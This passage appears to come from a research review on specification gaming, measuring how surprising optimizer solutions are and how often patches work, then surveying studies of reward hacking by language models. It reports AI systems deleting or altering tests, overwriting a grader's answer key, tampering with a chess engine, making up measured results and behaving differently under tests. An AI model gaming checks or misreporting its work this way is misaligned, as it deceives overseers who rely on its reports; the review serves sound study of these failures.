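For the light-seeking robots, L1 would contain four weights and two wheel speeds, and L2 would contain a phrase such as "loops towards the lamp". The designer and the observer can be the same person. Surprise is a condition of the test, so the same robot could pass with one observer and fail with another. *Detection and emergence* (Bonabeau and Dessalles, 1997) had also given the observer an explicit role in its definition.

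Ronald and Sipper (2001) concede that people are easily surprised, "as any novice magician will attest", so a test like this might seem too easy to pass. They argue that what matters is how quickly the surprise fades, which depends on how hard it is to get from the description in L1 to the one in L2.

This can rank cases differently than surprisal does. Suppose Karl Sims had given the falling creatures a probability of 1 percent, and Adrian Thompson had given the same probability to a chip that got worse when he disabled its unconnected cells. Both results would carry 6.6 bits of surprisal. But anyone who watches a tall creature fall over understands within seconds why it scored well. More than 20 years after Thompson's experiment, Lehman and colleagues could still explain his chip only in general terms. Thompson's chip is therefore the better candidate for emergence, and the more worrying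 surprise for an engineer who needs to fix something.

### Why most of the cases have no number

Nobody can look up the surprisal of the paused Tetris game or the circling boat, since their designers never published any probabilities. Asking the designers now wouldn't help much because of hindsight bias. Someone who has just learned how the boat scored its points may feel that this always had a 30 percent chance of happening, which is a surprisal of only 1.7 bits. If the designer would have said 1 percent beforehand, hindsight has lowered the estimated surprisal by nearly 5 bits.

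Lehman and colleagues argue that experimenters are generally well placed to report their own surprise. They seem well placed to report whether they were surprised, but less so to report how much. Experimenters recall their expectations after learning the explanation, which can make the result seem less surprising than it was, while the appeal of a good story gives them some reason to exaggerate their surprise. They could avoid both problems by writing down their probabilities before the run, as forecasters do.

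Even then, they can't list solutions that haven't occurred to them. If we give every unimagined solution a probability of zero, each has infinite surprisal, however minor it is. Physicists who dismissed a computer-designed quantum optics experiment as impossible, before it turned out to work, had in effect given it a probability of zero. A more careful designer could reserve 5 percent for "something I haven't thought of". This gives the whole category a surprisal of 4.3 bits, but there is no obvious way to divide that 5 percent between a boat that circles and one that drives backwards. Go is easier because the rules determine every legal move and there are millions of recorded human moves to learn from.

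A more basic problem is that surprisal depends on how we describe the result. If we pick one of the 65,536 light-seeking controllers at random, each has the same probability and a surprisal of exactly 16 bits, so the best Braitenberg controller is as surprising as the most ordinary spinner. They differ only once we sort the controllers into groups, such as "turns one way" and "turns towards the light", and we choose the groups. A more detailed description also makes any result look more surprising. With the designer's invented probabilities, "spins" has a surprisal of 6.6 bits. "Spins anticlockwise" has 7.6 if both directions seemed equally likely, and adding the exact width of the loops would raise the figure further.

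Designers can limit this problem by choosing the groups before they see the results and comparing solutions only within the same set of groups. They may still disagree about which groups are natural, even for Move 37. Its 13.3 bits are for a stone on one exact point of the board. Described only as a shoulder hit, it would carry fewer bits, because that description would also cover any ordinary shoulder hits available in that position.

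## When is an unexpected solution simply a better one?

Move 37's surprisal of 13.3 bits measures how rarely a person would have played it, and a terrible move could have had the same surprisal. Similarly, the intended class contains only solutions that the designer thought of, which may not include the best one. Lehman and colleagues group "legitimate solutions" separately in their collection. These exceed the experimenter's expectations without exploiting a bug or subverting the experimenter's intent. It isn't always clear which solutions belong in this group. For example, the two main collections of surprising solutions classify walking without feet differently.

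### Walking on elbows and hips

Antoine Cully's team wanted a six-legged robot that could adapt to a broken leg or motor in under two minutes. According to Lehman and colleagues, the team planned to prepare a large repertoire of gaits in a simulator, so that a damaged robot could try a few and settle on one that still worked. An evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites built the repertoire. It sorted gaits by the fraction of time that each of the six feet touched the ground, and kept the fastest gait it found for each combination. If we round each fraction to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, including one in which no foot ever touches the ground.

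The team thought the simulated robot could not walk without its feet touching the ground, but the algorithm found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The measurement left out the first few tenths of a second, so any foot contact while the robot turned over did not count.

Sumeet Batra's team got a similar result in 2024 with a simulated humanoid. Programs that train such robots usually end a trial when the torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time and keeps the thrashing after a fall from obscuring the good steps before it. Batra's team removed this rule to see what other gaits a search for variety would find. The robot immediately fell over and pushed itself along on its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, its feet barely touching the ground.

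Lehman and colleagues list the elbow gait among the valid solutions. Dharna and colleagues put the hip slide in their chapter on reward hacking and call it an exploit similar to the elbow gait, even though Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped write both collections. The difference seems hard to justify, because the teams that ran the experiments had both asked for as many kinds of gait as possible, including ones with very little foot contact, and both robots did well by that standard. The elbow gait might even be useful to a robot with several damaged feet. Someone who wanted a humanoid to walk across a room would have good reason to reject the slide, but Batra's team had not asked for that.

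### A step counter and a program with too few rules

Some solutions score higher, by the experimenters' own measure, than the experimenters thought possible. Laura Grabowski's team evolved "digital organisms", small programs that had to follow a trail of nutrients. An organism could sense whether there was a nutrient underneath it and whether it needed to turn. It gained points for covering more of the trail and lost points for stepping off it. It could not sense the end of the trail, so the researchers assumed that even the best organism would take one step too many. On a trail of 100 squares, with one point for each square and one point off for each mistake, the extra step would reduce a perfect score of 100 to 99.

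In one run, an organism got a perfect score. According to Lehman and colleagues, it had evolved a step counter and stopped after a fixed number of steps, exactly at the end of the trail.

Babak Hodjat was more suspicious of a good result. To try out a computing platform, he had it evolve rules for a multiplexer, a switch that uses some of its inputs (the address) to select which of the others to pass on. The platform produced solutions that seemed to have too few rules to do the job. The experimenters expected to find a bug in the scoring, so they tested one solution on every possible case, and it was correct on all of them.

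The solution took advantage of the order in which the platform evaluated its rules, which can reduce the number of rules needed. For example, in a small multiplexer with four addresses and a selected input that is either 0 or 1, an unordered list needs eight rules, one for each combination. If the program instead reads the list from the top and stops at the first rule that applies, it needs only four rules for the cases where the answer is 1, followed by "otherwise, 0". Counting the rules therefore leaves out the information contained in their order.

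### Bets that professionals copied

Libratus's oversized poker bets were extreme in a quantity and still good play. Some simple arithmetic shows why such a bet can be good or bad depending on who makes it. Suppose that there are 100 dollars in the pot and a player bets 10,000. The opponent can call, which wins 10,100 dollars if the bet is a bluff and loses 10,000 if it isn't. Calling breaks even if the probability of a bluff is

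10,000 / (10,000 + 10,100) ≈ 49.8%

For a bet of 100 dollars, the same calculation gives 33.3 percent. So almost half of a player's huge bets can be bluffs before opponents profit by calling. If the player makes huge bets only with excellent hands, opponents learn to fold, and the player usually wins just the 100 dollars already in the pot. A player who makes them with any hand loses a lot of money to anyone who waits for good cards and then calls.

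Libratus's developer, Noam Brown, similarly says that huge bets work "with the right balance of hands". No one can judge that balance from a single bet, since a beginner could bet the same amount as Libratus. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Brown recalls experts with the second-best possible hand taking five minutes to decide whether to call. Every evening they received a list of all the hands Libratus had held that day, and they still lost. Many said afterwards that they would use huge bets more, and the technique has since become much more popular in high-stakes poker.

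### Ten dimensions instead of nine

In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design quantum optics experiments. It started by randomly combining virtual versions of the lasers, beam splitters and other equipment in his laboratory. It calculated the quantum state that each arrangement would produce and saved useful arrangements as building blocks for later ones.

Krenn was looking for complex forms of entanglement, a quantum connection between particles. He explained it to Dharna and colleagues using colours: if two photons, or particles of light, can both be red, both green or both blue, their entanglement has three dimensions. Krenn gave the program two crystals and enough resources to make two such pairs. Two pairs with three possibilities each have 3 × 3 = 9 joint states, so he thought nine dimensions was the upper limit. When he came back a week later, the program had found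 a state with ten dimensions.

Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair. In the program's design, either the first crystal produced all four photons or the second one did, and the two possibilities existed together in a superposition. The photons' origin therefore became another property that could be entangled. After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, Krenn found that the program had rediscovered a technique he had not known about, from a famous experiment of the early 1990s.

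As in the search that put all the carbon atoms at one point, the simulation had produced a result that seemed physically impossible, but this time it was right. The limit of nine came from Krenn's own assumption. His team could soon apply the idea to many other cases by hand. It also led them to a link between such experiments and graph theory, the mathematics of networks, and several laboratories have since observed effects predicted from that link.

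### Larger sets and an altered answer key

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, produced both a mathematical discovery and some plain cheating. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line, chosen from a grid in which every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. The problem is to find the largest one. In two dimensions the grid has nine points, and the largest cap set has four. In higher dimensions there are far too many possible sets to check them all.

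FunSearch has a language model write short programs that assign each point a priority. A fixed procedure turns the priorities into a set, an evaluator checks and scores the set, and the language model modifies the more successful programs. The researchers noticed that some of the best programs gave the same priority to points that differed only by a certain rearrangement of their coordinates. They restricted the search to sets with this symmetry, which led to the largest improvement in 20 years to the known lower bound for cap sets.

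But Alex Novikov, a member of the team, also told Dharna and colleagues about programs that interfered with their own grading. Some returned complex numbers to scoring code written for ordinary ones, or lists of identical values that the code handled badly. FunSearch even found where the correct answer was stored in memory for comparison and replaced it with one that was easier to match.

The cap sets and the altered answer came from the same kind of search, which kept whatever scored well. But anyone can check a cap set without relying on that score, using a few lines of new code, whereas the cheating program has no result apart from its altered answer key. For any two points in the grid, exactly one other point completes the line, so the code only has to go through every pair and see whether that point is in the set. A set of 1,000 points has 499,500 pairs, which a computer can check in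 a moment.

### An exponent that many experts expected to be 2

Experts can also be wrong about a question they have studied for half a century. Multiplying two n × n matrices (tables of numbers) in the usual way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81, and the lowest exponent that any method can approach became known as ω. Since the answer has n² entries, ω can't be less than 2. Maier (2026) writes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that many researchers expected ω to be exactly 2. By 2026 the best upper bound was about 2.371.

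In early October 2026, OpenAI released a machine-generated proof that ω is at most 2.25. In November it released a second proof, showing that no method can do better. For matrices with 10,000 rows, n² is 100 million and n^2.25 is a billion, so if we ignore constant factors, the best possible method needs ten times as many operations as the optimists had hoped.

Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist, recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues often expressed "extreme confidence" that ω was 2. He had doubted this only because there was no strong argument for it. He was more shocked that anyone could prove a lower bound above 2 at all, which he had expected to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

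In this case the experts had expected the extreme value, the lowest that the size of the answer allows, but the true value, 9/4, lies between the limits. They were mistaken about a fact, so no one could reject 9/4 as the wrong kind of solution, as one might reject the hip slide.

### Approval after inspection

One way to separate welcome surprises from unwelcome ones is to ask the designers whether they accept a solution after examining it closely. They can then approve solutions they hadn't imagined, and they would accept the step counter and reject the altered answer key.

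How well designers can judge an unexpected solution depends on what they can see. The people judging the simulated robot hand approved of it when it only hovered in front of the object. The physicists working on the fusion controller did better, because they knew which coils it was using and what the strain might do to the reactor. A reviewer who saw only the steady plasma would probably have approved of the controller.

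Approval can also come too late to be useful. Hodjat's team at first mistook a correct program for a bug, and Krenn needed days to understand his result. Aaronson thinks it might take years to understand the recent AI proofs, including the one about ω, though he already assumes they are correct. If we waited for designers to understand a solution before calling it valid, some of the best ones would remain in doubt for a long time.

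### Working outside the test

Another test is to try the solution under conditions that played no part in the search. This exposes many simulator exploits, such as the moves that kept monsters from firing in the learned copy of Doom. Overbets passed such a test when professionals began to use them against one another.

If the step counter always stops after the same number of steps, it will stop too early on a longer trail and overshoot on a shorter one. Lehman and colleagues still count it as legitimate and call it elegant. Thompson's chip is similarly limited, since it worked only at the temperatures in his laboratory. These limits matter only if someone needs the solution to work on another trail or another chip.

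Someone also has to choose the new conditions. Hodjat's program gave the right answer for every possible input, but it would probably give wrong answers on a platform that evaluated its rules in a different order.

Unwelcome solutions can also work outside the test. The fusion controller stabilized plasma in a real reactor. A boat that circles for points in one copy of CoastRunners will do so in any copy with the same lagoon.

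### An independent check

Dharna and colleagues put more trust in science's corrective mechanisms, such as replication, experiments and mathematical proof. The matrix results had such checks. By the end of October, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) had proved the upper bound in a different way, with an explicit algorithm that is far too slow for practical use. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) had given another explicit algorithm. OpenAI supplied a proof of the exact value in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

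A check like this is useful only if the search can't influence it. FunSearch's evaluator was separate from the programs it graded, but the programs ran on the same machine and could reach its memory. Dharna and colleagues warn that an optimizer could learn to exploit a laboratory or even a proof checker.

The check also covers only the statement it was given. Maier points out that the Lean proof is about algorithms that add, subtract and multiply, while the theorem in OpenAI's paper also allows division. Strassen showed in 1973 that, over infinite number systems, division makes no difference to the exponent. But OpenAI's paper also gives a lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for matrices of every size, which the Lean proof doesn't cover. This gap matters because unchecked results can be wrong. In October, OpenAI withdrew three unformalized papers in algebraic geometry because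 of a sign error.

Outside mathematics, the harder problem is choosing the right statement to check. A second set of instruments would have confirmed that the fusion controller kept the plasma stable, and a recount would have confirmed the boat's score. An independent check can catch a false score, but it can't show that an accurate score measures the wrong thing.

Mathematicians can usually state exactly what they want to prove, but they also hope to learn why it is true. A computer can verify a proof without helping anyone understand it. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician who worked with the FunSearch team, said of FunSearch's programs, "When I study them, I learn something."

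## What happens after the designer rules the surprise out?

When designers reject a solution, they usually change the objective or the environment to exclude it and run the search again. If the solution was extreme only because it broke an unstated expectation, this change should produce the intended behaviour, but if optimizers tend toward extremes, the next solution should be strange too.

Yudkowsky makes the second prediction. For example, the broom that may not move more than 50 kilograms builds other brooms. He calls this pattern "nearest unblocked strategy", because the search moves to the best-scoring solution that is still allowed, which may be very similar to the forbidden one.

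Forbidding a solution doesn't change how the search ranks the others. If the search would settle on N kinds of unwanted solution ahead of the intended one, a designer who removes them one at a time needs N patches. A good patch can remove several kinds at once, and a careless one can add a new kind, but the number of patches a project needs still gives some idea of N.

### Jumping creatures that fell over

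Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump as high as possible, building on Karl Sims's work. According to Lehman and colleagues, he first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced real jumpers, about 15 cm tall, that got about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally it also produced towers that scored well without moving, because their centre of gravity started high.

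Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started lowest. A tower gets nothing under this rule, since its bottom block stays on the ground. Some of the new creatures improved on the earlier jumps nearly tenfold, again without jumping. They had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first, and swung the foot up into the air.

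A simple model shows why this body shape worked. Put a head of mass M on top of a uniform pole of length L, with a foot of mass m at the bottom. When the creature turns upside down, the head drops by L and the foot rises by L, while the middle of the pole ends up at the height where it began. With g for the strength of gravity, the energy this releases is

(M − m)gL

This is positive whenever the head is heavier than the foot, so the creature needs hardly any strength. At the top of its swing, the foot is about L above the ground, so the score is roughly the length of the pole. A creature with a 70 cm pole could score ten times as much as one that jumps 7 cm, even if it can't jump at all.

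The patch ruled out static towers, but a longer body was still the easiest way to get a higher score. Lehman and colleagues describe some of the somersaulting creatures as "extremely tall", so the search moved from one extreme of height to another. Scoring the height of whichever part was lowest at each moment might have avoided this, because both the tower and the somersault would have earned almost nothing. Lehman and colleagues don't say what Krcah tried next.

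### Organisms that stopped copying themselves during a test

Charles Ofria studied how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, cope with frequent mutations. Organisms could copy themselves faster by performing certain computing tasks, and Ofria wanted to remove this advantage to study resistance to harmful mutations separately. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

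Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. Lehman and colleagues call this "playing dead", but the organisms didn't need to know what a test was, because the system deleted fast mutants that copied themselves during the test and kept those that happened to stop.

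Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but copying rates continued to rise, because organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. Suppose that an organism performs a task with probability p, faces one test, and then has one chance to benefit. It has to skip the task during the test and perform it afterwards, so its chance of success is

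(1 − p) × p

This is zero if the organism never performs the task or always does. It is highest, at 25 percent, when p is one half, the middle of its range. The real organisms lived more complicated lives, but the model shows that a patch can lead to another unwanted solution without pushing anything to a limit.

Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. When he used a separate test, an organism could gain by behaving differently outside it. Under the new rule, he apparently measured copying where it actually took place, so organisms could no longer gain this way.

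### Repairs that passed the tests

GenProg is an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty computer programs. A user writes a set of tests, and the more of them a candidate program passes, the more offspring it gets. Lehman and colleagues report three ways in which it passed tests without repairing anything:

- MIT Lincoln Labs had it repair a sorting program and checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains no numbers that could be out of order.
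- Other researchers compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and because of how the test was written, it and all the other candidates then got perfect scores.
- A third project limited the processor time a program could use, to prevent runaway computation. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time.

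These were separate projects, so none of the exploits was a response to a patch for another. The sleeping programs come closest to the pattern Yudkowsky describes, since they appeared after the designers had banned too much computation. They went to the opposite extreme and computed nothing, though that isn't a very drastic result. In all three projects, changes to the fitness function or bans on certain behaviours "eventually" led to properly repaired programs. Lehman and colleagues don't say how many changes this took.

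### StarCraft agents and the order of events

The StarCraft agents that farmed their enemies' shields seem at first a better example of one exploit replacing another. The tasks in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) are small battles in which each agent controls one unit and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy army. The goal is to win as many battles as possible, but the default reward also gives points for damage and kills.

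*SMAClite* (2023) explains that the software scales this reward so that the total for a battle should lie between 0 and 20. The total can exceed 20, however, because health and shields regenerate. In an invented example, an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shields. Before bonuses and scaling, killing it before it regenerates earns 150 points. Stripping its shields four times, letting them regenerate in between, earns 200 and leaves the enemy alive to be attacked again.

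In other experiments, the agents ran out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over their units and played well enough to earn the reward for them. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents did this after the designers had patched the shield exploit. But Jakob Foerster, the researcher who supplied the story, places it in the "first experiments", which had no reward shaping. Farming shields makes sense only with a reward for damage, which is a form of shaping. The two exploits therefore probably arose under different rewards, and the escape from the controlled area probably came first.

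The designers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over, and the sources contain no reports of further trouble of this kind. Samvelyan and colleagues also stopped the agents' idle units from counterattacking automatically, to limit the built-in AI's influence, though they don't mention the escapes.

The shield exploit may have been harder to remove. According to *SMAClite*, regeneration could still push the total above 20 in 2023, so the patch may never have reached the version other researchers used, or may not have fully removed the incentive. Some tasks also make the exploit easy to find. Samvelyan and colleagues write that the only way to win on a map where three units face five Protoss ones is to lead the enemies around and kill them one after another. A long chase probably also gives shields time to regenerate, so agents learning this tactic are already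 close to finding the exploit.

### How often one patch was enough

Many patches in the two collections were simple and seem to have worked immediately. Kai Olav Ellefsen's team evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous. The experiment always alternated between edible and poisonous items, so the networks did well while ignoring the food. Randomizing the order solved the problem. In the video game NERO, robots that were meant to walk around walls evolved a wiggle that carried them over the walls instead. After the developers fixed a bug in the game engine, the robots went around the walls.

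Two of the newer cases involved automated judges. In ACES, one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model added comments that listed skills the puzzles didn't need, and the second copied them into its labels until the researchers showed it only the code. Rainbow Teaming searched for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers, but it also found prompts that made the judge mistake safe answers for unsafe ones. The team replaced the judge's scores with comparisons between answers, which were harder to exploit.

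Neither collection includes a count of how often patches worked, so the count below is the author's own. It covers only cases where the collections report what happened after the patch. Several changes made together count as one patch.

| Outcome | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| No further exploit reported after one patch | 12 | Sims's falling, twitching and self-colliding creatures; soft robots; NERO; alternating food; robot hand; Pokémon; StarCraft boundary; ACES; Rainbow Teaming; fusion controller |
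| Further exploits after the first patch | 2 | Ofria's organisms; hide-and-seek |
| Project abandoned | 1 | Carbon atoms |

One patch was enough in 12 of 15 cases, or 80 percent. The count leaves out GenProg, because the number of changes is unknown; Krcah's creatures, because the final outcome is unknown; and the StarCraft shields, because it is unclear whether the patch worked. But Krcah's first patch failed, and the shield patch may have. Counting both as failures lowers the share to 12 of 17, or about 70 percent.

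In most of these cases, adding the missing expectation restored the intended behaviour, or at least produced something the designers accepted. We would expect this if the original solutions were extreme mainly relative to the designers' expectations. Systems do sometimes move to the nearest unblocked strategy instead, but this was less common in the cases recorded here.

The prediction that the next solution will also be extreme fits the cases less well. Krcah's long poles fit it well. Ofria's organisms cut their copying rate to zero, but only during a test, and later settled on acting at random. After walls stopped the hide-and-seek agents from running away forever, they surfed on boxes, which was physically impossible but covered much less ground. The carbon search violated a second physical law, which the sources don't name.

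### Blocking a solution or removing its advantage

The patches that worked often removed the reason an unwanted solution scored well. Sims let his creatures settle before measuring their speed, which took away the advantage of every tall body. Krcah ruled out one behaviour of tall bodies but left another that scored even higher. The difference between these patches is easier to see in hindsight, and there are exceptions to the pattern. For example, the fusion team only took some coils away from its controller, apparently without adding mechanical strain to the objective, and still got a controller that the physicists could use.

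Sometimes designers don't need to block an exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent that learned Minecraft by imitating videos of people playing and was then trained further with reinforcement learning. If it clicked on a recipe and closed its inventory quickly enough, an item appeared that it couldn't use, but the reward function counted the item as obtained. A version that had imitated only the first few minutes of human games didn't get stuck on this trick. The trick was easier to find than the intended solution, but the researchers think this version was already better at making real tools, which lead to much larger rewards later.

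### What small searches can't tell us

A patch appears to have worked if nobody reports another exploit, but it may be that nobody noticed one. Lehman and colleagues point out that academic papers usually present the final, successful experiments as if they were the only ones, so some failed patches were probably never reported. But a series of failed patches also makes a better story, which would make failures overrepresented in published accounts.

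The result can also depend on how long the search continues. Box surfing appeared only after about 380 million games of hide-and-seek. If the researchers had stopped at 200 million, they might have counted the walls around the play area as another successful patch.

Defenders of the edge instantiation hypothesis can object more broadly that most of these programs searched small spaces with few loopholes. Once the food appeared in random order, Ellefsen's networks had little left to exploit. A system that can write software or persuade people has many more options, so N could be far larger. Yudkowsky expects the problem to be much milder in weaker systems, and warns that easy early patches could give developers false confidence. Dharna and colleagues similarly argue that retraining a model after each exploit is discovered can't reliably prevent the next one.

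The objection is reasonable, but it also limits how much the record can support the hypothesis. If we can learn little about strong systems from successful patches in weak ones, the case for edge instantiation has to rest on theory or on evidence from stronger searches.

NetHack provides a little evidence of that kind. Martin Klissarov's team trained an agent with a reward based on a language model's assessment of progress in the game. The agent's task was to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down in the dungeon. The software recorded success in an unprecedented 40 percent of attempts, but the agent was staying on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mold. This made it hallucinate, so that monsters kept changing their appearance, and the software recorded a success when one next to it looked like the Oracle.

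Earlier algorithms tested on the task had not found this loophole, and the researchers suspect that theirs did because it explored more thoroughly. The better search increased N without any change to the game. This is only one case, but it suggests that stronger systems will need more patches. It isn't evidence that their solutions will be more extreme in any quantity, since the agent only ate something it wasn't supposed to eat and then waited.

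## Do models that understand the request still depart from it, and how often?

A language model can usually describe what the person who set a task wanted, while Sims's falling creatures and the circling boat had no way to represent it. If surprising solutions arise because a search has no access to the designer's expectations, language models should produce far fewer of them. To test this, we need to know how often models depart from a request, which the examples so far don't show.

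### Stories without a denominator

Lehman and colleagues describe their 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions, as a "greatest hits" collection. Neither they nor Dharna and colleagues say how many runs went as planned. If the 90 submissions came from 1,000 experiments, about 9 percent of experiments produced a story worth sending in, compared with less than 0.1 percent if they came from 100,000.

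Lehman and colleagues write that the diversity of their anecdotes shows how "common and widespread" such surprises are. That diversity is good evidence that the surprises are widespread, but not that they are common, since surprises can occur in every laboratory and still be rare in each. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to measure how often surprises occur.

The selection could also make exploits look rarer than they are, because an exploit already familiar to everyone in a field is less interesting as an anecdote. Dharna and colleagues also left out most tests staged to provoke bad behaviour, although researchers count runs mainly in controlled tests.

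### Expected but still unwanted

Ofria's digital organisms stopped copying themselves during a test, though they had no concept of a test. Language models can write that they may be being tested. Anthropic checked whether its model Claude 3 Opus could find one sentence hidden among many documents. Dharna and colleagues recount that the model found the sentence, which was about pizza toppings. It also wrote that the sentence looked out of place among texts on programming and startups, and might be a joke or a test of its attention.

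Models that understand a request don't always behave differently from programs that can't. The software-repair program GenProg, which had no information about what a test was for, produced a candidate fix that deleted the files holding the correct answers. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI agents, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 struggled for 15 turns to set up a server and then deleted the test meant to check it.

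Developers now see this coming. Sims neither expected nor wanted his creatures to fall over, so the result was extreme relative to both his predictions and his wishes. Test gaming by language models is extreme only relative to what developers want, because they have seen enough of it to build benchmarks that measure it. It still counts as specification gaming by the definition that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues use, which doesn't require surprise.

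### Two early studies and their limits

In a 2025 study, Alexander Bondarenko and three colleagues instructed language models to beat a chess engine. Some models tampered with the opposing program instead of outplaying it. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, often did this without encouragement. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

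A person given the same instruction would almost certainly understand that "win" meant winning at chess. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that the study used a single toy setting, so we can learn little from its rates about other kinds of work.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published a report the same year on frontier models that gamed its tests. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, summarizes cases in which models found leaked solutions or copied the grader's answers. In one task, the agent had to speed up a program that trains a model while keeping the trained model essentially the same. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, which describes an independent attempt to repeat the finding, says METR reported gaming in almost 100 percent of runs on this task. It also calls this the most hackable task, because an agent could skip the training and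 return the existing result. The figure therefore gives a rate only for the task where gaming was easiest.

*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* describes a separate test that adapted scenarios from both studies. OpenAI's o3 gamed them by far the most, often even when the instructions forbade it. Claude Opus 4 gamed them less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the differences between models don't seem to be specific to one team's setup.

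### Thirteen models with an honest way to succeed

Some benchmarks use impossible tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) instead used tasks that can be solved honestly, such as finding certain records in a large log file. The shortcuts were like those in ordinary test setups, and the instructions did not mention cheating or oversight.

Each of 13 models received ten tasks of each of four kinds and 35 chains of up to seven linked tasks. An automatic classifier searched the logs for acts such as reading the grader's private data, changing a test or making up an intermediate result. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and disagreed with the classifier on three.

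DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, at 13.9 percent, followed by o3 at 11.8 percent. GPT-4o's rate was 0.9 percent. The classifier found no exploits by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5, but with a sample of this size, their true rates could still be as high as about 1.3 percent.

Where Thaman could see a model's reasoning, 72 percent of the exploits came with an explicit rationale, typically about saving time or working efficiently. One model wrote that it should prioritize a valid submission because time was short, then made up the results it was supposed to measure. It had clearly worked out what the checker would accept, but it didn't write that the designer would object. Written reasoning can also leave out what led to an action, so it isn't conclusive evidence of what a model understood.

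### Shortcuts that agents recognized

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates among seven agents. The agents had to build a program that makes predictions from a table of data and raise its score on a public test. Each of three tasks contained a shortcut that worked on the public test but not on a hidden one.

In one task the records came in groups, such as several records from the same device. The number to predict was

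y = (part that depends on the measurements) + (offset for the group) + noise

A program can estimate a group's offset from earlier records of the same group. This improves its score on the public test, where the same groups appear again, but not on the hidden test, where all the groups are new.

Two of the models under test, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also judged the runs, and on average they classified 57.1 percent as reward hacking. GLM-5.2, which was not under test, classified 59.5 percent of the same runs that way. The rates ranged from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate was low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the rest, its rate was 46.8 percent.

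A developer who had predicted the overall rate correctly would find gaming less surprising than honest work:

gaming: −log₂ 0.571 ≈ 0.8 bits

honest work: −log₂ 0.429 ≈ 1.2 bits

It is debatable whether all of this gaming was unintended. In half of the runs, the prompt asked only for the best public score. Using a group's past values is sensible if the same groups will keep appearing, which an agent could reasonably have assumed. In the other half, the prompt warned against overlapping groups and similar shortcuts. These runs are a better test of whether models depart from a request they understand. The gaming rate in them was still 54.0 percent, compared with 60.2 percent without the warning.

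| Study and condition | Models | Range of rates |
|---|---|---|
| Thaman, standard tasks | 13 | 0–13.9% |
| Thaman, harder versions | 13 | 1.2–22.3% |
| Prasad and colleagues, no warning | 7 | 20.5–78.9% |
| Prasad and colleagues, with warning | 7 | 21.1–73.3% |

In runs that both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 classified as hacking, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut at least 88 percent of the time. That awareness could mean regarding the shortcut as a success or doubting that it was valid. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9 percent of these runs and questioned its validity in only 1.1 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned its validity in 34.7 percent and submitted the solution anyway. Those runs are the clearest cases of a model departing from a request it apparently understood.

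### Telling a model what not to do

A warning in the prompt is a patch that works only if the system can read, so earlier systems couldn't use it. In the study by Prasad and colleagues, its effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2 to 37.8 percent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1 to 59.4 percent.

More specific instructions can work better. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models the role of a salesperson who was short of a quota and could reach it by recording invalid sales. When they told the models not to do this, the rate dropped to nearly zero. Similar instructions had less effect on programming tasks. The instructions also named the exact exploit, which a developer can do only after thinking of it.

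Thaman changed the environment instead, for example by protecting the files used for grading and checking each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share of tasks completed correctly hardly changed. In the earlier cases too, the patches that worked often removed the advantage of an unwanted solution. But Thaman warns that more capable models may find subtler exploits.

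### Searching for answers that weren't there

Gui's study, from November 2026, covers more recent models. While building training tasks for coding agents, Gui noticed that models were looking for the answers instead of working them out. The study tested eight models, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a separate baseline, on 20 problems from three large open-source projects. Each model tried each problem three times.

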